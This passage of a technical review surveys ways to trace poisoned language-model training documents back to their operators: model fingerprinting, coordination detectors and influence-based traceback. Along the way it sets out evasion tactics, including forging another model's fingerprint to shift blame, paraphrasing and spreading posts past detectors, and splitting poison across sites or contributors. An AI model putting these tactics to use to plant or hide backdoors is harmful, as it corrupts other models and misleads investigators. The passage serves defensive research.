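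The team doesn't know why the resemblance exists, though distillation is one possible reason. The resemblance could seriously mislead an investigation. Suppose a pool contains 100 documents by Claude and 100 by Kimi, and Kimi isn't on the list. If the classifier labels 95 of the first group and 85 of the second as Claude's, 47% of the documents it attributes to Claude are by Kimi. The investigator couldn't detect these errors from the classifier's confidence.

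An "unknown" category helps only if it represents models that are really unknown. Dietrich reported an F1 score of 0.978 with such a category, on analyses of new political statements. But the category consisted of text by the same two models, one Qwen and one Llama, in both training and testing, so the classifier had learned the style of these "unknown" models.

Another approach is to test one model at a time. Radvand and Duenyas (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, devised statistical tests of whether a particular model wrote a text, with a controlled rate of false positives. They proved that both false positives and misses become exponentially rarer as the text gets longer, provided the real source is distinguishable from the suspected model. A close relative of the suspected model may be too similar to tell apart from it in a text of realistic length.

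Investigators who have already grouped some documents can also test the group as a whole. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test of whether most items in a set came from a given model, even if some came from elsewhere. Such a test suits a poisoning campaign better than judging each document separately, but the researchers tried it on computer code, not prose.

### Forged fingerprints

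All of these errors happen without anyone trying to mislead the classifier. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate attempts to mislead classifiers. They had Gemini, Claude, Grok and GPT summarise the same news stories, scientific papers, chat conversations and how-to guides. On the unaltered summaries, four kinds of classifier identified the right model 85.9% of the time on average.

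The team then used a rewriting system to make each summary look as if a different, chosen model had written it. The system had no access to the classifiers used to judge the results. The classifiers attributed 60.8% of the rewritten summaries to the chosen model, compared with 33.1% for the best existing rewriting method. They still identified the true source in only about 14% of their judgements. The rewriting preserved the content about as well as the better existing methods.

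The forgery success rate ranged from 47.2% for scientific papers to 70.2% for news. Claude was the hardest model to imitate, with an average success rate of 39.7%, though the rate varied from 5% for scientific papers to 70% for news. The team also adapted the system to rewrite news summaries by Gemma, an open model from Google. Classifiers that included Gemma as a possible source attributed 68.3% of the rewritten summaries to the intended commercial model.

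These rates are much higher than those for simple attempts to imitate a person. The comparison is uneven, because Yuan's team trained a system to forge style and the classifiers had to choose one of only four models. When Gemma was added as a fifth option, the original system's success on news fell from 70.2% to 41.4%. An attacker can adapt to a longer list, but must first know or guess which models are on it.

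Forgery makes a classifier's label much weaker evidence of which model wrote a summary. If errors on untouched summaries were spread evenly, the classifiers would wrongly give a particular label to about 4.7% of other models' summaries. The label would then be about 18 times as probable if that model wrote the summary as if another did (a likelihood ratio of 0.859 / 0.047). If the alternative is that someone forged the summary, the ratio is only about 1.4 (0.859 / 0.608), which makes the label almost worthless as evidence. An investigator may not know which alternative applies.

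An operator could use this to shift blame to a rival. If investigators had publicly linked the rival's campaign to one model, the operator could give new documents that model's fingerprint, and a careless analyst might attribute them to the same campaign. The operator could also give different documents different fingerprints, so that one campaign looks like several. Yuan and colleagues studied only summaries, and nobody seems to have tried this with poisoned documents. They conclude that text alone can be misleading evidence of which model wrote it, even when the classifier is accurate on unmodified text.

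### From the same model to the same operator

Even a correct fingerprint identifies a model and not the operator. To conclude that documents with the same fingerprint have the same operator, an investigator has to accept three premises:

1. The same model wrote all the documents.
2. Hardly anyone else used that model to write documents of this kind.
3. Whoever used the model was working for a single operator.

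A matching label is not enough to establish the first premise, because the label may cover a whole family of models, an unlisted model that resembles the family, or a forgery. The classifier must also be accurate on the kind of text in question, which may be short, heavily constrained by its prompt, and in a language the classifier was not trained on.

For a model with millions of users, the second premise is false. Suppose one popular chatbot wrote all 250 poisoned documents in the earlier pool of 2,000, along with 30% of the innocent ones. An investigator who starts with one known poisoned document and a perfect classifier will find the other 249, but also 525 innocent documents, so only 32% of the matches are poisoned. The likelihood ratio is just 3.3, and a better classifier can't raise it, because an innocent document has a 30% chance of matching. To separate the chatbot's users from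 one another, the investigator would need other evidence, such as the provider's usage records.

A shared model can still be useful evidence when it is less common. If only 1% of the innocent documents came from it, the ratio would be 100 and the perfect classifier would return about 18 innocent documents. The relevant share is the one inside the pool, because a model that is rare on the web as a whole may be popular among people who write about a particular subject or in a particular language.

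If the model is private, nobody else's documents share its fingerprint, so false matches come only from the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the operator lightly adapted an open model, and the innocent documents all came from the unadapted version. A classifier that correctly identifies 70% of the documents from each version, like the one for the adapted Qwen, would find about 174 of the 249 other poisoned documents but wrongly include 525 innocent ones, a worse result than for the popular chatbot. If the private model were as distinctive as the best-separated student in the distillation tests, which was identified with 99.6% accuracy, there would be only about seven false matches.

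So the inference might hold for a heavily retrained private model, if the investigator has enough samples of its text and the operator hasn't rewritten that text to hide the fingerprint. This is an extrapolation, because none of these studies tried to find an unknown private model's documents in a web corpus. The test with 99.6% accuracy compared two known models on the same open-ended prompts, and paraphrasing and stripping lowered its accuracy to 83.1%.

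The third premise can fail even when the fingerprint is unique. A contractor might build one private model and use it for several clients. The model might also leak, or its owner might publish it. In each case, the fingerprint would connect the documents to the model, but the investigator would still have to establish who used it and for whom.

The style of a private model may at least be harder to forge, since a forger needs samples of its writing to imitate. That protection weakens once an investigator publishes the campaign's documents, because anyone can then imitate them.

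## Tests of coordination detectors on campaigns whose members are known

An operator can vary the wording of a campaign and the model that writes it, but someone still has to plant the documents, which means repeating similar actions. Researchers who study propaganda on social media look for this repetition. A coordination detector finds accounts, channels or sites whose behaviour is more alike than chance and shared interests explain, and it need not consider style.

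Meta uses the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour for accounts and other assets that work together to mislead people, with fake accounts central to the operation. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from coordinated behaviour, which is exceptional similarity in what users do, whether or not their accounts are genuine. Outsiders can measure this similarity, but they often lack the data to show that an account is fake. The same is true of an investigator who has only a training corpus.

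### From shared behaviour to groups of accounts

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, assume that genuine users act more or less independently, so a surprising lack of independence is evidence of coordination. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a behaviour that a campaign would probably repeat, such as sharing particular links or images.
2. Record which accounts did what, leaving out accounts with too little activity to judge.
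3. Score each pair of accounts by how much their behaviour overlaps, usually giving less weight to anything popular.
4. Drop the weak ties and look for groups among the accounts that are still connected.

One case study considered an operator who has a language model reword every message. The researchers guessed that the hashtags would stay the same, because the campaign still has to reach the same audience. Using tweets from around the 2018 US midterm elections, they listed each account's hashtags for the day in order and linked accounts with identical sequences of at least five. The method found 617 daily instances of coordination by 1,809 accounts. The largest group on one day had 404 accounts, all tweeting through an app called Backfire Trump, which campaigned for stricter gun laws. Those accounts were certainly coordinated, but their owners may have been real people who supported the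 cause.

A raw count of coincidences favours busy accounts, which have more chances to coincide. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, correct for this by dividing by the volume of posts:

w = c / √(n₁ × n₂)

Here c is the number of matching pairs of posts, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of posts by the two accounts. In a first test on news channels, raw counts ranked large ordinary channels above the target campaign, because channels that cover the same events publish many similar posts.

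### From accounts to websites

The same method can work on web documents, with sites in place of accounts and pages in place of posts. Suppose one site has 50 pages, another has 200, and 40 pairs of pages match. The weight of the tie between them is 40 / √(50 × 200), or 0.4. Two newspapers with 10,000 pages each might share 400 news agency stories, which is ten times as many matches, but the weight of their tie is only 400 / 10,000, or 0.04.

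The formula needs some care with websites. Two one-page sites that match once have a weight of 1, so a minimum site size is needed to exclude very small sites. If all the pages on two sites follow one template, every page on the first matches every page on the second, which in the example above would make 10,000 pairs and a weight of 100.

Planted comments are a worse problem because they sit on other people's sites. If two unrelated sites have 500 pages each and share one matching comment, their weight is 1/500, or 0.002, far below that of the two newspapers. For such a campaign, the investigator would have to compare the comments themselves, or the accounts that posted them if the usernames survive.

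### Finding matching pages with MinHash

To decide whether two pages match, a program can list every run of five consecutive words on each page. The pages' Jaccard similarity is the number of runs on both pages divided by the number on either. Comparing the full lists for every pair of pages in a corpus would take too long, so corpus builders use MinHash, which turns each run into an effectively random number and keeps only the lowest number for each page. Any run on either page is equally likely to produce the lowest number overall, so the chance that both pages have the same minimum equals their Jaccard similarity. Repeating this with different random numberings gives each page a short list of minimums, called its signature.

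*FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a large multilingual corpus, used signatures of 112 numbers in 14 groups of 8. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one group. For a Jaccard similarity of J, the probability of that is:

P = 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

MinHash finds a match 92% of the time when J is 0.8 but only 5% of the time when J is 0.5, so light editing is often enough to prevent a match. If someone changes one word in twenty on a 500-word page, each change breaks five runs, J falls to about 0.6, and MinHash finds the match only about 20% of the time. A thorough paraphrase would leave almost no runs in common.

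Embeddings can find copies that MinHash misses. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) tested both approaches on 27,210 historical newswire documents with 122,876 known duplicate pairs. Neural methods did significantly better than hashing, and one of them processed 10 million articles on a single graphics card within hours. But the test pairs were imperfect copies of the same article, and nobody had reworded them to avoid detection.

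### What a corpus keeps

Corpus builders already search for near-duplicates in order to delete them. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes keeping only one randomly chosen page from each cluster of duplicates. According to *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), MinHash reduced the FineWeb-Edu corpus from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion. If an operator put the same text on 200 sites, the finished corpus might contain one copy and no sign of the other 199. A few more could survive, because FineWeb's builders removed duplicates from each Common Crawl snapshot separately, and *ManufactuBERT* (2025) reports that many duplicates remain across snapshots.

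Deduplication also weakens the poison, since the model trains on fewer copies. An operator who wants 250 documents to reach the model therefore has a reason to make them all different. Campaigns that survive deduplication will tend to be ones that MinHash cannot group.

Some dataset builders keep part of the evidence of duplication. FineWeb2 records the number of pages in each cluster of duplicates, and *K2-V2* (2025) describes a corpus with detailed statistics on its clusters. The software behind *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a Portuguese collection, can keep every duplicate and label it with its cluster. *Infini-News* (2026) leaves duplicates in its archive of 1.3 billion news articles from Common Crawl so that researchers can follow a passage from outlet to outlet over time.

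Other links between sites survive to different degrees.

| Link between two sites | In the finished corpus | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate text | Mostly deleted, sometimes with a count of the copies | Raw crawl |
| Paraphrased text | Usually present | Raw crawl |
| Shared template | Order and wording of the main text, but not menus or footers | Raw page code |
| Citations of each other | Names in the text, but usually not link addresses | Raw page code |
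| Timing | At best, the date of the crawl | Dates on the page, other web archives |
| Hosting and ownership | At best, the page's address | Page code, registration and server records |

MinHash's weakness is less severe for templated text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) notes that MinHash is very good at finding documents that differ only in a few names, and filler text that many sites repeat to attract search engines. The loss of timing information is among the most serious, because detectors on social media look for activity that coincides within minutes or hours, while a crawler may reach a page months after its publication.

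A web page's raw code can contain stronger evidence of who owns the site than anything in the text. *Who Funds Misinformation?* (2022) linked news sites that used the same account for advertising or measuring traffic. The method works only on sites that use such services. The researchers found at least one usable account identifier on 385 fake news sites and 1,025 real ones.

### Tests on campaigns that platforms removed

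Most tests of coordination detectors use accounts that a platform removed for taking part in an information operation, a campaign to manipulate public opinion. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 methods on 26 such operations. Methods that relied on one behaviour worked only when the operation used that behaviour. Counting shared retweets, for example, failed on the Iranian campaigns. A method that combined four behaviours with their timing had the best average rank on the paper's main measure of precision.

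Even the better methods did poorly at finding an operation's members. The highest median F1 score was 0.39, and that was for whichever detected group best matched the known members. A real investigator would not know which group to pick. The labels also leave out any accounts that the platform missed. Operations that hide well are probably underrepresented, so the tests may make detection look easier than it is.

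### Model-written campaigns among real Telegram channels

The TeleTwin experiment, from October 2026, avoided the labelling problem by creating its own campaigns. Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected 1.07 million messages dated March to August 2025 from 195 public channels on the messaging app Telegram. The channels covered the wars between Israel, Gaza and Iran to varying degrees. The researchers then added invented channels to this data, without posting anything on Telegram.

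Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. For each channel, the language model Qwen2.5-72B imitated the voice of a real one and wrote ten ordinary posts a day in response to real headlines. Each channel also published four posts a day promoting a fictional story, or one a day in the quiet campaigns. Some stories included distinctive names, such as that of an invented relief group accused of diverting aid. Others were vague rumours, such as one that a new humanitarian corridor would open.

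The channels copied the story word for word, paraphrased it, split it between English and Russian, or retold it in their borrowed voices. They posted within five minutes of one another or spread their posts over six hours, with or without a shared link. The researchers tested 20 combinations and generated each one three times.

They used five detectors, which looked for:

- identical text within an hour
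- the same link within an hour
- posts in the same two-minute periods more often than the channels' activity would predict
- similar wording within six hours
- similar meaning within six hours, using embeddings that place a sentence near its translation

For the detectors that compare pairs of posts, a channel's score was the sum of its five largest weights under the formula above. The table gives each detector's AUC for campaigns of ten channels, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows the share of campaign members among the ten channels that scored highest for similar meaning.

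| Campaign | Identical text | Shared link | Timing | Similar wording | Similar meaning | Top ten correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, posted together, with link | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, posted together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, spread out | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, spread out, with link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
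| English and Russian, spread out | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vague rumour, paraphrased, spread out | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Vague rumour in borrowed voices, spread out, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

The first three detectors worked only when the campaign showed the behaviour they were designed to detect. An operator could defeat all three with almost no effort by rewording the posts, spreading them out and leaving out the link together. Similar wording was a more robust signal, but it was weaker for vague rumours and small campaigns, with an AUC of 0.63 for five channels that paraphrased.

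Similarity of meaning found every busy campaign, with an AUC of 1.00, even when half the channels wrote in another language. The AUCs for the quiet campaigns were still respectable, at 0.94 and 0.87, but few of the channels ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. Where the AUC was 0.94, the top ten included one campaign channel on average. Where it was 0.87, only one of the 30 channels at the top of the three lists was a campaign channel. Picking channels at random would have done about as well, since the campaign made up 5% of the total.

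A rough calculation shows that the quiet campaigns were so hard to find because their channels were about as similar to one another as the most alike tenth of ordinary channels. In a busy campaign, 4 of a channel's 14 daily posts promoted the story. If each of these matched one post on every other campaign channel, and nothing else matched, each tie would have a weight of 0.29 and the five strongest would add up to 1.4. In a quiet campaign, 1 post in 11 promoted the story, so the total would be 0.45. Among real channels with no campaign present, half scored above 0.14 and a tenth scored above 0.44.

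By the same reasoning, a website devoted to a campaign should stand out, but one that publishes ten ordinary articles for every planted one may not. The results for matching posts by similar meaning are probably too optimistic for a training corpus, for two reasons. First, the stories were fictional, so no real channel had reason to repeat them, whereas innocent sites may repeat a real claim. Second, the detector compared only posts published within six hours of each other. Without publication times, an investigator would have to compare pages from any date, which would add many accidental matches.

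### Whose channels the detectors flag by mistake

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also set each detector's threshold low enough to find 80% of the campaign channels and counted how many real channels it flagged. The detector for similar meaning flagged at most 0.3% of real channels in any busy campaign. For the quiet campaign in borrowed voices, it flagged 16.6%, or roughly 32 real channels for every 8 from the campaign. The proportion of false matches would be far higher in a search of millions of sites.

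These mistakes were unevenly spread across political communities. The detector flagged 30% of channels with an alternative view of geopolitics, 29% of those that collect open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran. It flagged 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones, and no Israeli ones. During the war between Israel and Iran, the detector for similar wording instead flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones.

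Some of these groups are too small for precise rates, but the researchers' explanation is plausible. The channels most at risk were those that already resemble one another, such as aggregators that relay reports from the same agencies and state-aligned outlets that repeat each other's material.

Even a developer who only wants to clean a corpus, not accuse anyone, would need to check error rates for each community before deleting anything. Losing a third of what one community wrote would change what the model learns about that community's views.

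### When models also write the background

The researchers then repeated part of the experiment in a simulation. They used Qwen2.5-72B to simulate 100 of the Telegram channels, giving it each channel's description and a few of its real posts. They also replayed the real messages of 20 state-affiliated channels so that the simulated channels had news to react to.

All five detectors failed in the simulation. The detector based on similar meaning had perfectly identified a paraphrased campaign in the real data, but on the same kind of campaign in the simulation it had AUCs of 0.61 and 0.58 in two runs. To find 80% of the campaign channels across the simulation's tests, it also had to flag between 62 and 72 of the 120 other channels.

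The main reason was that the simulated channels were so alike. Their median score for similar meaning was 6.1 with no campaign present, about 40 times the real channels' 0.14. They all reacted to the same headlines in the same model's style, so ordinary activity already looked like a coordinated campaign.

The campaign channels also averaged 45.5 ordinary posts a day instead of ten, so their four campaign posts made up 8% of their output, slightly less than in the quiet campaigns. This dilution alone would have made the campaign hard to pick out, but it doesn't explain an AUC of about 0.6, because the quiet campaigns had AUCs of 0.94 and 0.87 against a real background.

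This simulation is an extreme case, because text on the web comes from people and from many models with many different prompts. It was also not a close copy of Telegram, since a simple classifier could distinguish the simulated posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96. The result still suggests that, on subjects where a few popular chatbots write much of the text, similarity of meaning may fail as a sign of coordination for the same reason that a model's fingerprint does, because unrelated people used the same model.

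The simulation also showed that a detector based on content cannot easily distinguish a campaign's members from the people it has persuaded. When ordinary simulated channels followed the campaign, some restated its story in their own posts. In each of two runs with paraphrased posts, 15 channels did this. The detector wrongly flagged 64 to 66 channels in each run, including 11 of these 15. When no ordinary channel followed the campaign, none repeated its story.

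### Similarity without an operator

The main objection to coordination detectors is that unrelated people often behave alike. Newspapers print the same agency reports, and supporters of a cause post the same slogans on the same day. Pacheco and colleagues note that share buttons on news sites produce identical messages from strangers, and they say that similar content alone is not evidence of coordination.

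The objection applies equally to websites. Infini-News describes using the same text search to find both coordinated operations and legitimate syndication. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) grouped sites by how stories spread between them. One cluster contained 338 sites with innocuous local names that largely repeated the same text, while two others contained 885 fairly mainstream sites and 492 local ones. The clustering did not distinguish suspicious groups from ordinary ones, so the researchers had to look at what the sites published.

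A detector can estimate how much similarity to expect by chance and count only the excess. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, list every use of a hashtag, link or retweet alongside the account responsible, then shuffle the items among the accounts. In principle, this preserves how active each account is and how popular each item is, but breaks any other connection between them. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74. Shuffling produced a similarity that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but over 90% of the time for the more active pair.

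Comparison with shuffled data deals fairly well with popular agency stories, but not with shared interests. The shuffled data contain no communities or topics, so two sites about the same obscure subject will still look connected. On nine operations, the best version of the method had an average AUC of about 0.75. Results ranged from 1.00 for one Venezuelan operation to 0.34, worse than guessing, for an Iranian one.

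It is also unclear how much similarity an investigator should attribute to ordinary causes. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, compared four null models (models of what happens without coordination) on the 26 operations from the earlier benchmark. The simplest assumed only that accounts or types of activity have active periods. The most demanding also allowed for many people reacting to a popular item at once. It recovered the operations worst, partly because it treated some real coordination as a normal reaction. Its median F1 was 0.18, compared with 0.40 for the best simple model.

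The simple models may not be better for real investigations. The benchmark includes only a sample of ordinary accounts and at most 100 posts from each, taken from the dates of the operation. The team suspects that this sampling made the operations artificially easy to distinguish from ordinary accounts by timing.

The same study gives evidence against the common practice of treating any unusually dense group as a campaign. Under one null model, theory predicted that the operation would be undetectable in 51 cases. A search still found a significantly dense group in 47 of them, but only 15 of those groups contained more of the operation's members than a random selection would.

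The team also worked out how strong a signal has to be before a detector can notice it. Let μ be the average score of pairs inside the group, measured in standard deviations above the average for unrelated pairs. If the group has k members in a population of n, one practical test can detect that it exists when:

μ > √n / (k − 1)

Detecting a group of 250 coordinated sites would require a μ of about 12.7 among 10 million sites, but only 0.18 in a pool of 2,000. The average signal in the real operations was between 0.37 and 3.43, depending on the null model, so a typical operation of that size would be easy to detect in the small pool but probably not in the whole population. The formula assumes that the scores are independent and that every pair of sites has something to compare. Most sites on the web share nothing, so 12.7 is too high for the web. However, identifying the members of a group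 is harder than detecting that the group exists.

In theory, combining M independent and equally strong signals lowers the required μ by a factor of √M. In practice, different members of an operation used different behaviours, and combining signals never brought an operation into the easily detectable range unless a single behaviour already had. Combining them still means the investigator does not have to guess in advance which behaviour a campaign will use.

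Another safeguard is to compare suspected accounts with ordinary ones. Iannucci and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Pantè and others re-examined claims of coordination between different countries' operations. Once the researchers included ordinary accounts, they found no statistical evidence for those claims. For a suspected network of websites, the comparison group would be sites on the same subject, in the same language and of similar size.

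In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network in which ten agents run by a language model promoted a political candidate to 40 others. Agents that knew only who their teammates were coordinated almost as strongly as agents that held regular votes on strategy. Close coordination therefore doesn't show that an operator scripted each action.

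The best way to avoid mistaking innocent similarity for coordination is to look for features that unrelated sites have little reason to share. Pacheco and colleagues did this by requiring long, identical sequences of hashtags. On websites, a shared advertising account or rare trigger phrase is stronger evidence than a shared opinion or subject. The trigger phrase may survive in the corpus, but an investigator would have to go back to the raw page code to find the advertising account.

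## Tests of tracing a model's behaviour back to the documents that caused it

Traceback starts with something a model did, such as giving a false answer, and works back to the training documents that caused it, whereas stylometry and coordination detectors start with documents and look for signs of a common source. An investigator can use traceback without knowing what the poisoned documents look like, but needs the model, its training data and often checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Traceback is therefore mainly a tool for developers.

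A practical method for tracing a false answer to its source has to estimate a document's effect without retraining the model, and it has to account for documents that act as a group. Deleting a document, retraining the model and checking whether the false answer disappears would take far too much computation if repeated for every suspect document in a large model's training data. It would also miss most of the poisoned documents, because if 250 of them promote the same false answer, the model can still learn it from the other 249 after any one is deleted.

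### Discarding the innocent data

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, dealt with the group problem by searching for innocent data and discarding it. Their method has five steps:

1. For each training item, estimate how the model's last layer would change if the model forgot that item.
2. Sort the items into two clusters, so that items with similar effects go together.
3. Make the model forget one cluster. A short round of extra training teaches it to treat every answer as equally likely for those items, while keeping its answers for the rest.
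4. Test the bad output again. If the model is still at least as confident in it, the cluster is innocent and the program discards it.
5. Repeat with the remaining items until the program can discard nothing more.

One test used a classifier trained on 50,000 small images. A tenth of them had a yellow square and a wrong label, which made the square a trigger. The model's loss on a bad output, which is low when the model is confident in that output, started at 0.09. It fell to 0.02 after unlearning an innocent cluster of images and rose to 6.91 after unlearning a poisoned one, which made the two easy to distinguish.

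Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%. The largest dataset had 2.6 million images, and the search took about three and a half hours on one graphics card. But all the models were image classifiers or malware detectors, which choose from a fixed list of labels, and none of the data was text. In the image backdoor tests, poison made up 10% of the training data, over 60,000 times its share of the training data for the largest model in the 250-document study. At that smaller share, the clustering step might not separate the poison from the rest of the data.

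Most of the poisoned data that the method missed had little effect on the model. In a test where the trigger was a pair of glasses, retraining without the missed photos lowered the attack's success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when the same number of randomly chosen poisoned photos were removed. Missing such data matters little for repairing a model, but a planted document that had no effect is still evidence for someone investigating the operator, and traceback will tend to overlook it.

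### Scoring each document's influence

Influence estimation scores each training document individually. Training on a document shifts the model's parameters in a particular direction, called the document's gradient. The investigator can also calculate a gradient for the bad output. If the two gradients point the same way, training on the document made the bad output more likely. A common method takes the dot product of the two gradients at several checkpoints and adds up the results.

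*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) found that this kind of score systematically misses poison. Once a model has learned a document well, its loss on that document is low and the document's gradient becomes very small. Models often learn poison quickly because a trigger is a simple pattern.

Suppose a poisoned document's gradient has a length of 0.01 and points almost the same way as the bad output's, with a cosine similarity of 0.9. An innocent document that the model finds difficult has a gradient of length 5 and a similarity of only 0.1. If the bad output's gradient has a length of 1, the scores are 0.009 for the poisoned document and 0.5 for the innocent one. Hammoudeh and Lowd's correction divides out the lengths, which leaves 0.9 and 0.1:

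influence = sum over checkpoints of (learning rate × cosine similarity of the two gradients)

The learning rate is the size of the steps that training was taking at that checkpoint.

In a deliberately easy test, the researchers added 150 handwritten zeros, labelled as aeroplanes, to 10,000 photos of frogs and aeroplanes. They then used four existing estimators to find which training images had made the model call a new zero an aeroplane. None of the estimators consistently ranked the handwritten zeros among the five most influential images, but all four did after the correction.

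The researchers also tested the corrected score on text, with 50 poisoned examples among 67,349 clean ones from film reviews. The model, RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters), classified reviews as positive or negative. The score identified the poisoned examples almost perfectly. This test is closer to the problem of a poisoned corpus than the image tests are, because poison made up only 0.07% of the data, but the model was classifying text rather than generating it.

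Influence scores can also help a developer who doesn't yet know which outputs are bad. An ordinary output usually has many weak influences, while the target of an attack has an unusual number of very strong ones, so Hammoudeh and Lowd ranked outputs by how extreme their strongest influences were. A language model might show the same pattern without an attack, because a true answer about an obscure village may depend on only a few pages.

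These scores are hard to use on a pretraining corpus, mainly because they take so much computation. Calculating a document's gradient at one checkpoint takes about as much computation as training on the document once. If the developer trained on each document once, scoring the whole corpus at a single checkpoint would therefore take about as much computation as training the model. Storage is also a problem. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the gradients for 10 million documents would take up about 160 petabytes at two bytes per number.

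A developer can reduce both the computation and the storage. Using gradients from only the last layer or two avoids most of the backward half of the calculation. Compressing each gradient by a random projection approximately preserves the similarities, and at 1,000 numbers per document it would shrink the 160 petabytes to 20 gigabytes. The model would still have to process every document at every checkpoint, so a developer would probably want to narrow the corpus first with a method that needs less computation.

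### Tracing poison to a contributor

Some organisations, such as hospitals and banks, train a model together without showing one another their data. If poisoned data corrupts the model, they need to know which of them supplied it. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) combines the influence scores of individual training items into a score for each contributor. It averages only each contributor's highest-scoring items, because a few poisoned items would barely change an average over everything the contributor supplied.

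The team compared this with an existing method that makes the model forget one contributor's data at a time and checks whether the bad output stops. In the main tests, ten contributors supplied images, and the attacker divided the poison among one to four of them. The table gives the share of malicious contributors that each method flagged, with thresholds meant to flag only 0.1% of innocent contributors.

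| Attack | UTrace, one malicious contributor | UTrace, four | Forgetting, one malicious contributor | Forgetting, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger and wrong labels (BadNets) | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong labels for one subgroup (Subpopulation) | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Subtle changes aimed at one image (Witches' Brew) | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Subtle changes and a hidden trigger (Sleeper Agent) | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |

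Spreading the poison across contributors was a very effective way to avoid being flagged, except in the crudest attack. The forgetting method has the same weakness as deleting one document at a time. If two contributors supply the same poison, the model can forget either one's and still learn the behaviour from the other's. Rose and colleagues proved that in an idealised case, even retraining from scratch without one of the two would change nothing. UTrace's scores don't depend on how many other copies exist, but each contributor's share of the poison still shrinks as the attacker spreads it.

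UTrace ranked contributors much more reliably than it flagged them. When four contributors shared the Witches' Brew poison, UTrace flagged none of them, but the contributor with the highest score was malicious every time. An investigator would have known whom to examine first, even though the scores were too weak to justify accusing anyone.

This result may be relevant to indirect poisoning, in which none of the documents contain the intended behaviour. Witches' Brew alters images until their gradients align with the target's, and the planted text in *Winter Soldier* pushed a model towards its secret response in much the same way. An influence score measures this alignment, so it might find such text when a search for shared wording or claims would not. However, the only text model in UTrace's tests was a film-review classifier.

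Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, studied poisoning in federated learning, where contributors keep their data and send only changes to the model, and a server combines these changes. The team's method, FLForensics, saves some of the changes and scores each contributor by how far its changes moved the model towards the bad output being traced.

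In tests with 100 contributors, 20 of them malicious, that score alone usually flagged 10–13% of the innocent ones. An innocent contributor with a lot of cat data will push the model towards answering "cat" for any picture, including the attacker's. FLForensics therefore calculates a second score, using an unrelated input with the same label. The innocent contributor scores highly on both inputs, while a malicious one scores highly only on the attacker's. Adding the second score reduced the share of innocent contributors flagged to between 0 and 4% in every test, including one in which the contributors held tweets.

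Having many malicious contributors did little to hide them. When 40 of the 100 contributors were malicious, FLForensics missed two of them and flagged no innocent ones. This is consistent with the UTrace results, because each malicious contributor here carried out the full attack, whereas Rose and colleagues had the attacker divide the poison among contributors. Malicious contributors were harder to find when they attacked only occasionally. When each attacked in a random fifth of the training rounds, FLForensics missed 35% of them, but the attack worked only 20% of the time.

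The second score suggests a useful check for language models. A website that publishes a lot about one company will probably influence everything the model writes about that company. An investigator could therefore trace both the suspicious answer and a harmless one on the same subject, then concentrate on documents that matter much more for the suspicious answer. Jia and colleagues did not try anything like this with a model that writes text, so this is only an analogy.

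### How a website differs from a contributor

Websites in a crawl differ from contributors to shared training, who are known before training starts and each supply a substantial amount of data. The UTrace experiments had only 10 or 20 contributors and FLForensics had up to 100, at least a tenth of them malicious. A web corpus may draw on millions of sites, almost all of them innocent. At UTrace's intended false positive rate of 0.1%, a search of a million sites would flag about 1,000 innocent ones, and at 4% it would flag about 40,000.

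An operator can also create new sites cheaply. If the operator put 250 poisoned documents on 250 sites, one on each, UTrace's average over each contributor's top items (32 in the image tests) would be of little use, and the investigator would have to go back to scoring individual documents. Planted comments are a worse problem, because Traceback might correctly find the page that caused the bad output, but the site's owner would be a victim of the campaign and not its source.

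Traceback might work better on a group of sites that other evidence, such as a shared advertising account, already connects. The investigator could add up the influence of the whole group, which would undo some of the attacker's benefit from spreading the poison. The investigator would have to find the connection first, so traceback would test a suspected network rather than discover one.

### Finding the source of a language model's answer

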